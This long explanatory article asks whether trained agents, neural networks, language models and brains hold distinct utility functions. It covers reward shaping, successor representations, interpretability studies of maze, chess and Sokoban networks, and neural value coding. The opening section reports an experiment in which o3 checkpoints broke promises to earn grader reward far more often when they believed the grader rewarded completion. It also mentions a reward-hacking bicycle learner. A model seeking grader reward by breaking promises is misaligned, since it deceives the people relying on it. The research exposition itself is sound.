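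Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained the first copy on invented documents stating that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second on documents stating the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. At a late checkpoint, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. At an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

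Neither a fixed desire to finish tasks nor a wish to please the leadership can explain the gap between 87% and 9%. At least in this setting, changing the late checkpoint's beliefs about the grader had an effect we would expect from changing its utilities. But as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The experiment changed a belief about reward but didn't locate a stored reward function.

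*Physics of RL* (2026) gives one reason longer and broader training might have this effect. In its mathematical model, habits that suit a single task compete with reasoning about reward, which can help on many tasks. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the habits do, adding more varied tasks eventually makes it dominate. The post describes this as a toy model whose assumptions still need testing.

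### Moving foresight into the reward

A technique called reward shaping gives some support to Turner's second conclusion, that reward doesn't express how good things are. Trainers often add rewards for progress, because a learner that gets reward only at the end may take a long time to find it. But when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learner in 1998 for riding a simulated bicycle towards a target, it learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly.

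Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to add rewards without this danger. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with 0 for states that end the run. Then replace the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that an agent's reward function can be changed without changing the best policy in any environment. The change uses any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds to each step's reward the discounted number for the next state minus the number for the current one. The paper also proves that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

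In the corridor, we can use the values as the potential, so Φ is 0.9 at s0, 1 at s1 and 0 at the goal.

| Step | Old reward | Calculation | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance from s0 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 | 0 |
| Wait at s0 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 | −0.09 |
| Advance from s1 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 | 0 |
| Wait at s1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 | −0.1 |

The best policy still advances at every step. Its total reward is now 0 from either state, so the new value function is 0 everywhere. The new rewards are the old advantages. An agent with the old reward has to look two steps ahead from s0 to see any reason to advance, but an agent with the new reward can take the action with the highest immediate reward, much as in the greedy pair that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, because the new reward already accounts for the later rewards that the old value function tracked.

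The new reward makes waiting bad instead of neutral, and the goal neutral instead of good. Most of the potentials cancel when we add up the rewards over a whole run, even though this change seems to break the condition that a utility function should be unique up to scale and zero point. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, after one more step of discounting, when it leaves, so only the starting state's potential remains.

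| Run from s0 | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Advance, advance | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wait, advance, advance | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Advance, wait, advance | 0.81 | −0.09 |

Shaping lowers every total by 0.9. If the outcomes are whole runs from s0, this changes only the zero point of their utilities, so both reward functions represent the same utility function. If the outcomes are single steps, reaching the goal is good under one reward function but not under the other.

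### What data about an agent can't detect

Skalse and colleagues study which changes to a reward function an observer could not detect even with unlimited data and knowledge of how the agent or the judge turns rewards into choices. The answer depends on the kind of data.

| Kind of data | Changes it can't detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in each state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
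| Choices of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results |
| Q-values | Moving reward between an action's possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to steps that no run can include |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Changes to steps that can't happen |

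The agent in the second row chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·A), where A is the action's advantage under the best policy and β measures how reliable the agent is. With β = 10, it advances about 71% of the time from s0 and 73% from s1. An observer can learn more about the reward from this agent's mistakes than from perfect choices. If the reward at the goal were 2 instead of 1, a perfect agent would make the same choices as before, but this one would advance from s1 about 88% of the time. Shaping still has no effect, because it leaves every advantage unchanged.

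Some changes to an agent's reward can't be detected from its Q-values. If advancing from s1 succeeds only half the time, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal has the same average as a reward of 0.5 for each attempt, successful or not. The agent's Q-values and choices are therefore the same under either reward. A judge who compared a successful attempt with a failed one could tell the two rewards apart.

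Comparing parts of runs can also detect shaping. Under the old reward, a clip of the agent moving from s0 to s1 and a clip of it waiting at s0 are both worth 0, but under the new reward the first is better by 0.09. This assumes that the judge considers only the reward within each clip. Most people would probably prefer the clip that shows progress, because they expect the agent to reach the goal later. A program that learned a reward function from their answers could then record that expectation as part of the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn more generally, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, that reward functions, whether people write them or programs learn them, often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it.

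### Two agents with equivalent rewards

Suppose two programs plan perfectly in the corridor, but one stores the old reward and the other stores the new one. They make identical choices, so we can tell which program has which reward only by reading the code. The meaning of this difference is less clear.

Altering the part doesn't distinguish the two programs if we make the same alteration to both. Subtracting 2 from the reward for reaching the goal makes both programs avoid the goal, because the shaping terms still cancel. Rearranging the corridor doesn't distinguish them either, if both programs calculate the reward for any new step by the same formulas.

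The two programs do act differently if the discount changes. Suppose s0 also has an exit that gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the run. The shaped reward for taking it is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. With a discount of 0.9, both programs go to the goal, because the first compares 0.9 with 0.6 and the second compares 0 with −0.3. If someone changes both discounts to 0.5 and leaves the stored rewards alone, the first program calculates a value of 0.5 for going to the goal and takes the exit instead. The second still compares 0 with −0.3 and goes to the goal, because its stored rewards contain the results of planning with a discount of 0.9.

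So the code shows how each program would respond to changes in its other parts. We might reasonably say that the second program stores some of its planning in its reward, but it would be just as accurate to say that it dislikes waiting and exits. The first description is simpler, since a table with two rewards, for the goal and the exit, explains all the numbers in the second program's table. However, that simpler table isn't stored anywhere in the second program.

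A designer can also put the same numbers in either the reward or the agent's initial estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives only the original rewards but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. He proved that the two make the same updates throughout learning and, for a broad range of policies, behave indistinguishably.

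For example, suppose each learner waits once at s0. The one with shaping rewards starts with Q-values of 0 and receives −0.09, so its δ is −0.09. The other starts with Q-values of 0.9 at s0 and 1 at s1. It receives 0 and its estimate for s0 is still 0.9, so its δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9, which is also −0.09. The potential looks like a goal in the first learner, where it is part of the reward for each step, and like a belief in the second, where it is an initial estimate of future reward that experience will correct. The response-to-evidence test classifies the potential differently in the two programs, although they learn the same things at the same time.

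### Storing predictions and rewards apart

The trouble with a value function is that it combines predictions and rewards in a single number. In 1993, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed storing the predictions separately, in what he called the successor representation. For each starting point, the agent stores how often it expects to arrive at every other state, with later arrivals discounted. It also stores a reward weight w for each state. The value is then

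V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · w(s′)

where M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of arrivals at s′ after starting from s. (Dayan also counted the starting state, but leaving it out fits a reward that comes on arrival.)

Suppose waiting is not allowed in the corridor with the exit. The weights are 1 for the goal, 0.6 for the exit and 0 for s1.

| First move from s0 | Arrivals at s1 | Arrivals at the goal | Arrivals at the exit | Value | Value if the goal's weight is 0.5 |
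|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Take the exit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent advances. If someone lowers the goal's weight to 0.5, the agent takes the exit on its next run without any new experience, and its predictions of where each move leads stay the same. This satisfies the test of altering the part.

An agent that stores only values can't make the same change. It has a 0.9 for advancing and a 0.6 for the exit, but the 0.9 could have come from a reward of 1 at the goal or a reward of 0.9 at s1. Someone who wanted the agent to care less about the goal would have to work out how much of each stored value depended on the goal. If the reward at the goal fell to 0.5, the agent would have to learn this by going there. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would need four more trips to the goal before its estimate for advancing fell below 0.6, to about 0.59.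 Animal researchers use a similar change, called devaluation, to test whether an animal is acting from habit. An agent that keeps only its actor has no value to correct, so it would keep advancing until further training changed its policy.

An agent that uses the successor representation also passes the test of role in the computation, since it multiplies predictions by weights and compares the results across actions. Its predictions are easier to defend as beliefs than the umbrella programs' probabilities were. The agent can learn them by exploring without any reward, using a version of the Bellman equation that counts arrivals instead of reward. Doubling every prediction about the goal and halving the goal's weight would still leave every choice unchanged, but the doubled predictions would be wrong about how often the agent gets there, and it would correct them over the next few runs. Of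 the agents considered so far, this one has the best case for a separate utility function.

Even so, the agent's predictions depend on its policy. Suppose there is an annex next to s1 that the agent has never entered, because it always goes from s1 to the goal. Now the annex gets a weight of 2 and the goal's weight drops to 0.5. Going to s1 and then to the annex would be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. But the agent's stored predictions for advancing include 0.9 arrivals at the goal and none at the annex, so it values advancing at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and takes the exit. An agent that planned a new route from a stored map of the corridor would go to the annex.

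The agent's weights rank the annex first, yet it leaves by the exit every time unless something makes it explore. Its prediction table was accurate about what would happen under its old policy, which was aimed at the old goal. That goal therefore still affects its choices through the table, even after someone has removed it from the weights. In *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, Gwern describes the successor representation as partly a model of the world and partly a set of habits, which fits this failure.

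Shaping remains possible too. If the weights were 0 for s1, 0 for the goal and −0.3 for the exit, the original agent would compute 0 for advancing and −0.3 for leaving, and would make the same choice by the same margin. Lowering the goal's weight by 0.5 would again send it to the exit, since advancing would be worth −0.45. For whole runs from s0, these weights differ from the earlier ones only in their zero point, but they imply that the agent dislikes the exit, whereas the earlier ones imply that it likes the goal.

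Whether the 1 is a utility also depends on where the weights come from. If a programmer set it and no experience can change it, it passes the response-to-evidence test for a utility. But agents usually learn their weights from the rewards they receive. If the trainer stops giving reward at the goal, the weight falls towards 0, much as a forecast would. The 1 could then be the agent's estimate of how much reward it will get there. If so, it is a belief, and the agent's goal, if it has one, is reward.

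## Goals in trained neural networks

A programmer who gives an agent a successor representation decides in advance to store predictions in one table and rewards in another. Most neural networks have no such division. They contain thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, and the training process sets all of them. Someone with a copy of the network can read every weight and repeat every calculation, but none of its parts are labeled.

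A network turns an input into an output by computing numbers, called activations, one layer after another. Researchers who look for goals usually apply the test of altering the part by guessing what some of the activations represent, changing them partway through the calculation, and checking whether the network then behaves as they predicted.

### A network that looks for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues had trained by rewarding it whenever it reached a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights and uses a picture of the maze to choose each move. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region, so a habit of going to the corner earned as much reward as a habit of going to the cheese.

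Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese about 71% of the time. In many of the others it went towards the corner. The test of origin in training would identify the cheese as the goal, since only the cheese earned reward, but the network learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese also seemed to influence its choice, even when the number of steps to it was the same. An agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would ignore that distance, because it can't walk through walls.

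About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. In 11 of these channels, the high activations track the cheese's location in the maze. Mini and colleagues replaced those channels' activations with ones from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

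They then set one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels steered the network slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

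### Wanting a square or seeing cheese there

The edit might have changed what the network wants, or it might have changed where the network "thinks" the cheese is. To see why the behaviour fits both, suppose that the network is drawn to each square x with a strength of

pull(x) = c(x) · w

where c(x) is the channel's activation for that square and w is how strongly the later layers respond to it. The real network is more complicated, but the difficulty is the same. Suppose the cheese is at square A, where c is 1, and w is 2. Setting c to 5 at an empty square B gives B a pull of 10 against A's 2, so the network goes to B.

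| | c as a belief | c as a desire |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of c at B | How strongly the network takes B to contain cheese | How much it wants to be at B |
| Meaning of w | How much it wants cheese | How readily it acts on its desires |
| Effect of the edit | A false belief about B | A new desire for B |
| On reaching B | It has made a mistake | It has what it wanted |

The response-to-evidence test favours the first reading, because the channel changes when someone moves the cheese. But a desire for a means to an end responds to evidence too. Someone who wants to go to a shop, for example, stops wanting to when they learn it is closed. The test therefore shows that c isn't a fixed utility, but c could still be a derived desire, like the value of a place in the corridor.

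The answer also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are getting cheese and not getting cheese, the edit keeps their ranking and changes which square seems to lead to cheese. If the outcomes are squares, the edit changes the ranking itself. Whether the edit changes a belief or a goal therefore depends on the answer to Rajcic and Søgaard's question about whether a mouse is after this piece of cheese or any cheese.

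In a second experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the network was running. The network then went for the cheese much less often. In most of the mazes they looked at, it behaved as though the cheese weren't there, so they think the subtraction probably stops it from seeing cheese at that location. But an agent that saw the cheese and had lost interest in it would also go to the corner, so the experiment doesn't settle which of these happened.

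To distinguish blindness to cheese from indifference to it, we need a situation where cheese matters to an agent that doesn't want it. Suppose someone retrained only the layers after the channels, with a penalty for touching cheese. If the unchanged channels then helped the network avoid the cheese, they would be serving the opposite goal, and it would be natural to say they represent where the cheese is. If the retrained layers couldn't use the channels this way, that would support the desire reading.

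The existing evidence somewhat favours the belief reading. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the network tended to ignore the apparent cheese, as it often ignores real cheese in such places. So the later layers seem to weigh the channels' information against other things before the network moves. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, which is fair if "goal" means the object that the network approaches. But the later weights, which the edits did not change, probably determine whether the network approaches cheese or avoids it.

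They also found a possible representation of a goal's strength. They took the activations for a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right, subtracted the activations for the original maze, and added the difference to the network's activations. This made the network more likely to go to the top-right corner. They suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going there. But the difference comes from a change in the maze's layout, so it could also represent a belief that the path is open. Subtracting the difference didn't make the network less likely to go to the corner, which is hard to explain if it represents a priority.

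### Future moves in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for plans in Leela's policy network alone, without the search that Leela normally adds. The network has 109 million weights and proposes a move from a single position. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

The study used 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each side's turn as one. A network that found the knight move by looking ahead would need some record of h4.

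For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the square they had altered and the square where the first move lands, replacing the activations for the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

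They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over 10% of the puzzles. They then trained a probe, a simple model that takes a network's activations as input, to predict where the third move would land. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

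This information is best described as a plan. Changing a goal should make the network aim for something else, but disrupting this information only made it worse at finding the winning move. The information could also be called a forecast, since the third move is what the network itself would play after Black's reply, and an agent's forecast of its own next move is hard to distinguish from an intention.

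These experiments don't isolate a number for winning. Jenner and colleagues found components that seem to work out the consequences of the third move, such as which squares the rook would attack from h4. Something must then make checkmate count in a move's favour, but it could be spread over many weights. The test of origin doesn't help much, because this version of the network was trained to imitate the results of an earlier version's searches. Winning mattered in its training only because those searches were aimed at winning.

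Jenner and colleagues studied difficult puzzles and a single line of play in each. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors, or leanings towards some moves, can override the look-ahead. If so, someone who found the network's plan would still need to know whether the network would follow it.

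### Routes for pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how boxes move. The network keeps activations from one move to the next and runs through its layers three times before each move.

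Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either reading could also be "never". Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five moves at the start of a level.

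To test whether the network uses these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Player's route: edit | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: edit | Box's route: random patterns |
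|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Whenever an edit succeeded, the boxes still ended up on the targets. The edits therefore changed the means but not the end, which is good evidence that these activations are a plan. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on what the network later did, including which open squares it did not use, so the most natural reading of "never" is "never going there", rather than a belief that the square is blocked or a dislike of it.

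*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how another network of the same design builds its routes. It identifies 59 channels that store them. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. The network's weights extend each route a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

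Taufeeque and colleagues note that these activations also resemble Q-values. Targets make them positive and obstacles make them negative, and the network follows the higher ones. On this reading, the same numbers are both a plan and a value function. But they differ from the values that the training reward implies. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, yet the activations don't decrease as routes get longer.

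The network still tends to take short routes because they connect first. For example, if routes grow by two squares per round, a four-square route connects after two rounds and a six-square route after three. By then the shorter route may already be suppressing the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

The preference for short routes therefore comes from the order in which routes connect, not from a stored number that the network compares. Under the test of unlimited computation, routes of any length could grow in one round, so both would connect together and the preference should disappear. By this test, the preference would be a by-product of limited computation, although the trainers had included a penalty for each step in the reward. By the same test, speed was part of the goal in a chess engine that subtracts points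 for slow mates.

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning. The network constructs routes to targets, evaluates them and discards bad ones. But other channels mark where the targets are, and editing those would raise the same question as editing the cheese channels.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

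We know from the rules of Sokoban that filling the targets is the end and that routes are means to it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for cases where we don't know the goal. The measure follows Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior.

To apply the measure, someone first chooses a decision and a utility function U that the decision might serve. For every level of success that an agent could have at maximising U, they then find the most random policy with that level of success. This avoids assuming anything else about the agent. For a single decision, these policies have the form

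π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where s is the situation, d is the option chosen, the sum is over all options d′, and β is how reliably the agent pursues U. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better the best of these policies predicts the real policy π than a uniform guess among n options does:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

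In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right and chooses the side with the cheese 80% of the time. Let U be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 2, which gives the mouse a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 of going to the cheese. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options.

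Changing the scale or zero point of U has no effect on MEG. If every utility doubles, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. A constant added to every utility cancels out of the fraction. These changes ordinarily don't affect which preferences a utility function represents. But MEG also stays the same when U is multiplied by a negative number, which reverses the preferences. With −1 for the cheese and 1 for missing it, the best β is −log 2 and the score is again 0.19. This is the reversal of signs from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative whenever an agent does worse by U than a random one would, which amounts to assuming that agents tend to get what they want.

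If no one knows which utility function to try, MEG can instead measure how directed a decision is at a variable, by taking the highest score for any utility function on that variable. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a decision D that can affect a final target T only through an intermediate variable S. More exactly, once S is known, D must carry no further information about T. In that case,

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

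so the decision looks at least as directed at the intermediate variable as at the target. To see why, take any utility function on T, and give each value of S the average utility of what follows from it. Every option then has the same expected utility as before, so the new function predicts the decision just as well. There may also be a function on S that predicts it better.

Suppose a mouse can take cheddar, brie or nothing, and either cheese relieves its hunger. If it takes each cheese half the time, its score is log 1.5, or about 0.41, for both hunger and the food it gets. If it always takes cheddar, its score for hunger is still 0.41, because a utility function on hunger doesn't help predict which cheese it will take, but its score for food rises to log 3, or about 1.10. The mouse might like cheddar for its own sake, or it might only want to relieve its hunger and always use cheddar to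 do it.

This theorem is useful because an agent directed at something next week must show it in what it does to the world tomorrow, so an observer doesn't have to wait. But someone who looked for an agent's final goal by finding the variable with the highest score would tend to pick out its means instead. At the extreme, any policy that always takes the same action in a given situation has the maximum score for its own actions, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair again.

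In MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, making a task easier by adding more goal squares lowered the best policy's score for the true reward. Its score for an unspecified utility function stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goal.

Changing the link between a means and an end can show which is which. If cheddar stopped relieving hunger, a mouse that knew this and wanted only to relieve its hunger would switch to brie. Moving the cheese away from the corner was roughly this kind of test for Langosco's maze network, and it showed that neither the cheese nor the corner was simply a means to the other. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may be those that keep predicting behaviour through such changes. MEG itself measures behaviour only in the conditions that someone has chosen, and does not take the algorithm into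 account.

### Utilities in language models

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring how directed a language model is at the text it produces would tell us little. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead asked 23 language models about states of the world. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer and presenting each pair in both orders.

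They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

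These results show that a utility function can represent the models' choices fairly well, but not that the models contain one. To look for a utility function inside the models, Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict μ and σ² from a model's activations while it read a single outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models have internal representations of utility.

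But a probe can read information that a network never uses. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes had put weight on channels that only correlated with the plan. Edits based on the probe for the player's movement changed the network's action as intended 20.7% of the time, versus 53.2% for edits made directly to the network's channels. Showing that a language model chooses by its "utility" activations would require changing them and seeing its choices change to match.

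Even that wouldn't show that the activations are utilities. A model trained on human writing has presumably learned which outcomes people consider good, and it could use this knowledge to give the answer people would expect from it. The number would then be a belief about people, and the model's goal, if it has one, would be to answer as expected. Højmark and colleagues' 2026 experiment gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because they changed what a model did by changing what it believed its grader would reward. The cheese channel is ambiguous in the same way, but researchers could move the cheese to see what the channel's activations followed, and they have no comparable test here.

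Many of the 500 outcomes are also means to other things. Receiving $500,000 is good mainly because of what money buys, so its fitted utility must include beliefs about that. Mazeika and colleagues found evidence of this using 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations that led to a good or bad ending with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations were closer to those a value function would assign, given a reward for each ending. This match disappeared when they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones. They take this as a sign that the models value some things as means to others. It also suggests that the fitted utilities are partly forecasts, like a chess engine's scores.

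The best-known result in "Utility Engineering", calculated from GPT-4o's choices, is that the model would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The paper adds that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. It treats the pattern of forced choices as the model's real values, but another observer could give more weight to the denial, or object that a model with no preference between nationalities wasn't allowed to say so. Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about measuring goals objectively are persuasive here, because the calculation produces an exchange rate from whatever answers the model gives.

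Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change the utilities of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, by retraining it to choose as a simulated assembly of citizens would. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Training can therefore change a model's choices consistently without anyone first locating a component that holds its utilities. In open-ended questions, the model picked its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before the retraining and 30.0% afterwards, so a utility function fitted to its forced choices failed to predict most of its open-ended answers.

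## The search for a value signal in the brain

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' choices and then looked for matching activations inside the models. Neuroscientists have done much the same with animals and people for about twenty years. They infer from subjects' choices how much they value each option, then look for neurons whose activity follows those values. This field, neuroeconomics, has concentrated on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the brain just above the eyes.

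### Neurons that follow the value of juice

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from 931 neurons while monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. A monkey that prefers juice A will still take juice B if the offer of B is large enough. In one session, the monkey valued one drop of A about as much as 4.1 drops of B. This exchange rate puts every offer on a single scale, so three drops of A are worth about 12.3 drops of B.

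Some neurons followed the value of one of the two offers. Others followed the value of the juice the monkey chose, and would fire about equally when it chose one drop of A and when it chose four drops of B. A third group responded to which juice the monkey chose. The responses didn't depend on which juice was on the left or on how the monkey moved to make its choice. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad took this to suggest that the monkeys were choosing between goods rather than actions.

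If these neurons represent value, their firing should give the same exchange rate between A and B as the monkey's choices. When a drop of A is worth 3.2 drops of B, each extra drop of A should raise a neuron's firing 3.2 times as much as each extra drop of B. In an example from a talk by Padoa-Schioppa (2010), the rate was 3.2 from the monkey's choices and 3.0 ± 1.4 from one neuron's firing. The two rates are close, but the uncertainty is large enough that the match could be partly luck. He made the same comparison for 817 responses.

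*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review, questions whether the brain has a common currency for value but also describes evidence for one. In people, activity in the same brain regions seems to track the value of money, smells, tastes and faces, and activity in part of one region tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at attractive faces.

### A scale that changes with the offers

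A utility function would give the same drop of juice the same number whatever else was on offer. In an early experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons instead responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. But *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2008) reports that a neuron's response to one juice usually doesn't depend on which other juice is available.

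The range of values in a session does affect how the neurons fire. Suppose a neuron's firing always rises by 20 spikes a second between the lowest and highest values on offer. If juice A ranges from 0 to 4 units of value and juice B from 0 to 10, an offer of A worth 3 raises firing by 15 spikes a second, and an offer of B worth 5 raises it by only 10. A monkey that only compared the two rates would take A, although B is worth more to it. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) found that changing the ranges doesn't change monkeys' preferences, and concluded that the rest of the decision circuit corrects for this adaptation.

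*Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions* (Xie and Padoa-Schioppa, 2016) found that a neuron that represents one good can come to represent another when the context changes. A firing rate of 15 therefore has no fixed meaning. This doesn't rule out a utility function, since a program could store its utilities in different units each day and convert them before comparing. But reading the utilities would require the conversion as well as the firing rates. Similarly, the pull of the cheese in the maze network depended on both the channel and the layers after it.

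### Stimulating the neurons

Neurons whose activity varies with value might not influence choice, just as a probe can find information that a network never uses. Researchers can test this by passing an electric current through the region. But the neurons for juice A and juice B are mixed together, so a current can't activate only one group. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) found two ways around this in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*.

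In their first experiment, the monkeys saw one offer and then the other, and a current of at least 100 microamps disrupted the region during one of them. In 29 sessions with the current on during the first offer, the monkeys' choices shifted towards the second. In 25 sessions with it on during the second offer, their choices shifted towards the first and also became less consistent. Ballesta and colleagues think the current interfered with working out the value of the offer on the screen and, during the second offer, with comparing the two offers.

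The second experiment used the neurons' adaptation to range. Each spike represents more value when the range is wider, so with the numbers above, a weak current that adds 2 spikes a second to every neuron has the same effect as adding 0.4 to the value of A and 1 to the value of B. The current should therefore make the monkey favour whichever juice has the wider range. Ballesta and colleagues tested this in 97 sessions with a current of 50 microamps, and the choices shifted as predicted. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was at least 0.34, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. They also ran pairs of sessions with the same juices and electrode position but different ranges, and the shift tended to change with the ranges. So the result doesn't come from an electrode that happened to be near the neurons for one juice.

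This is better evidence than any edit to the cheese channels, because the prediction depended on a theory of how much value each spike represents. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) later found, in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison without altering the values of the offers.

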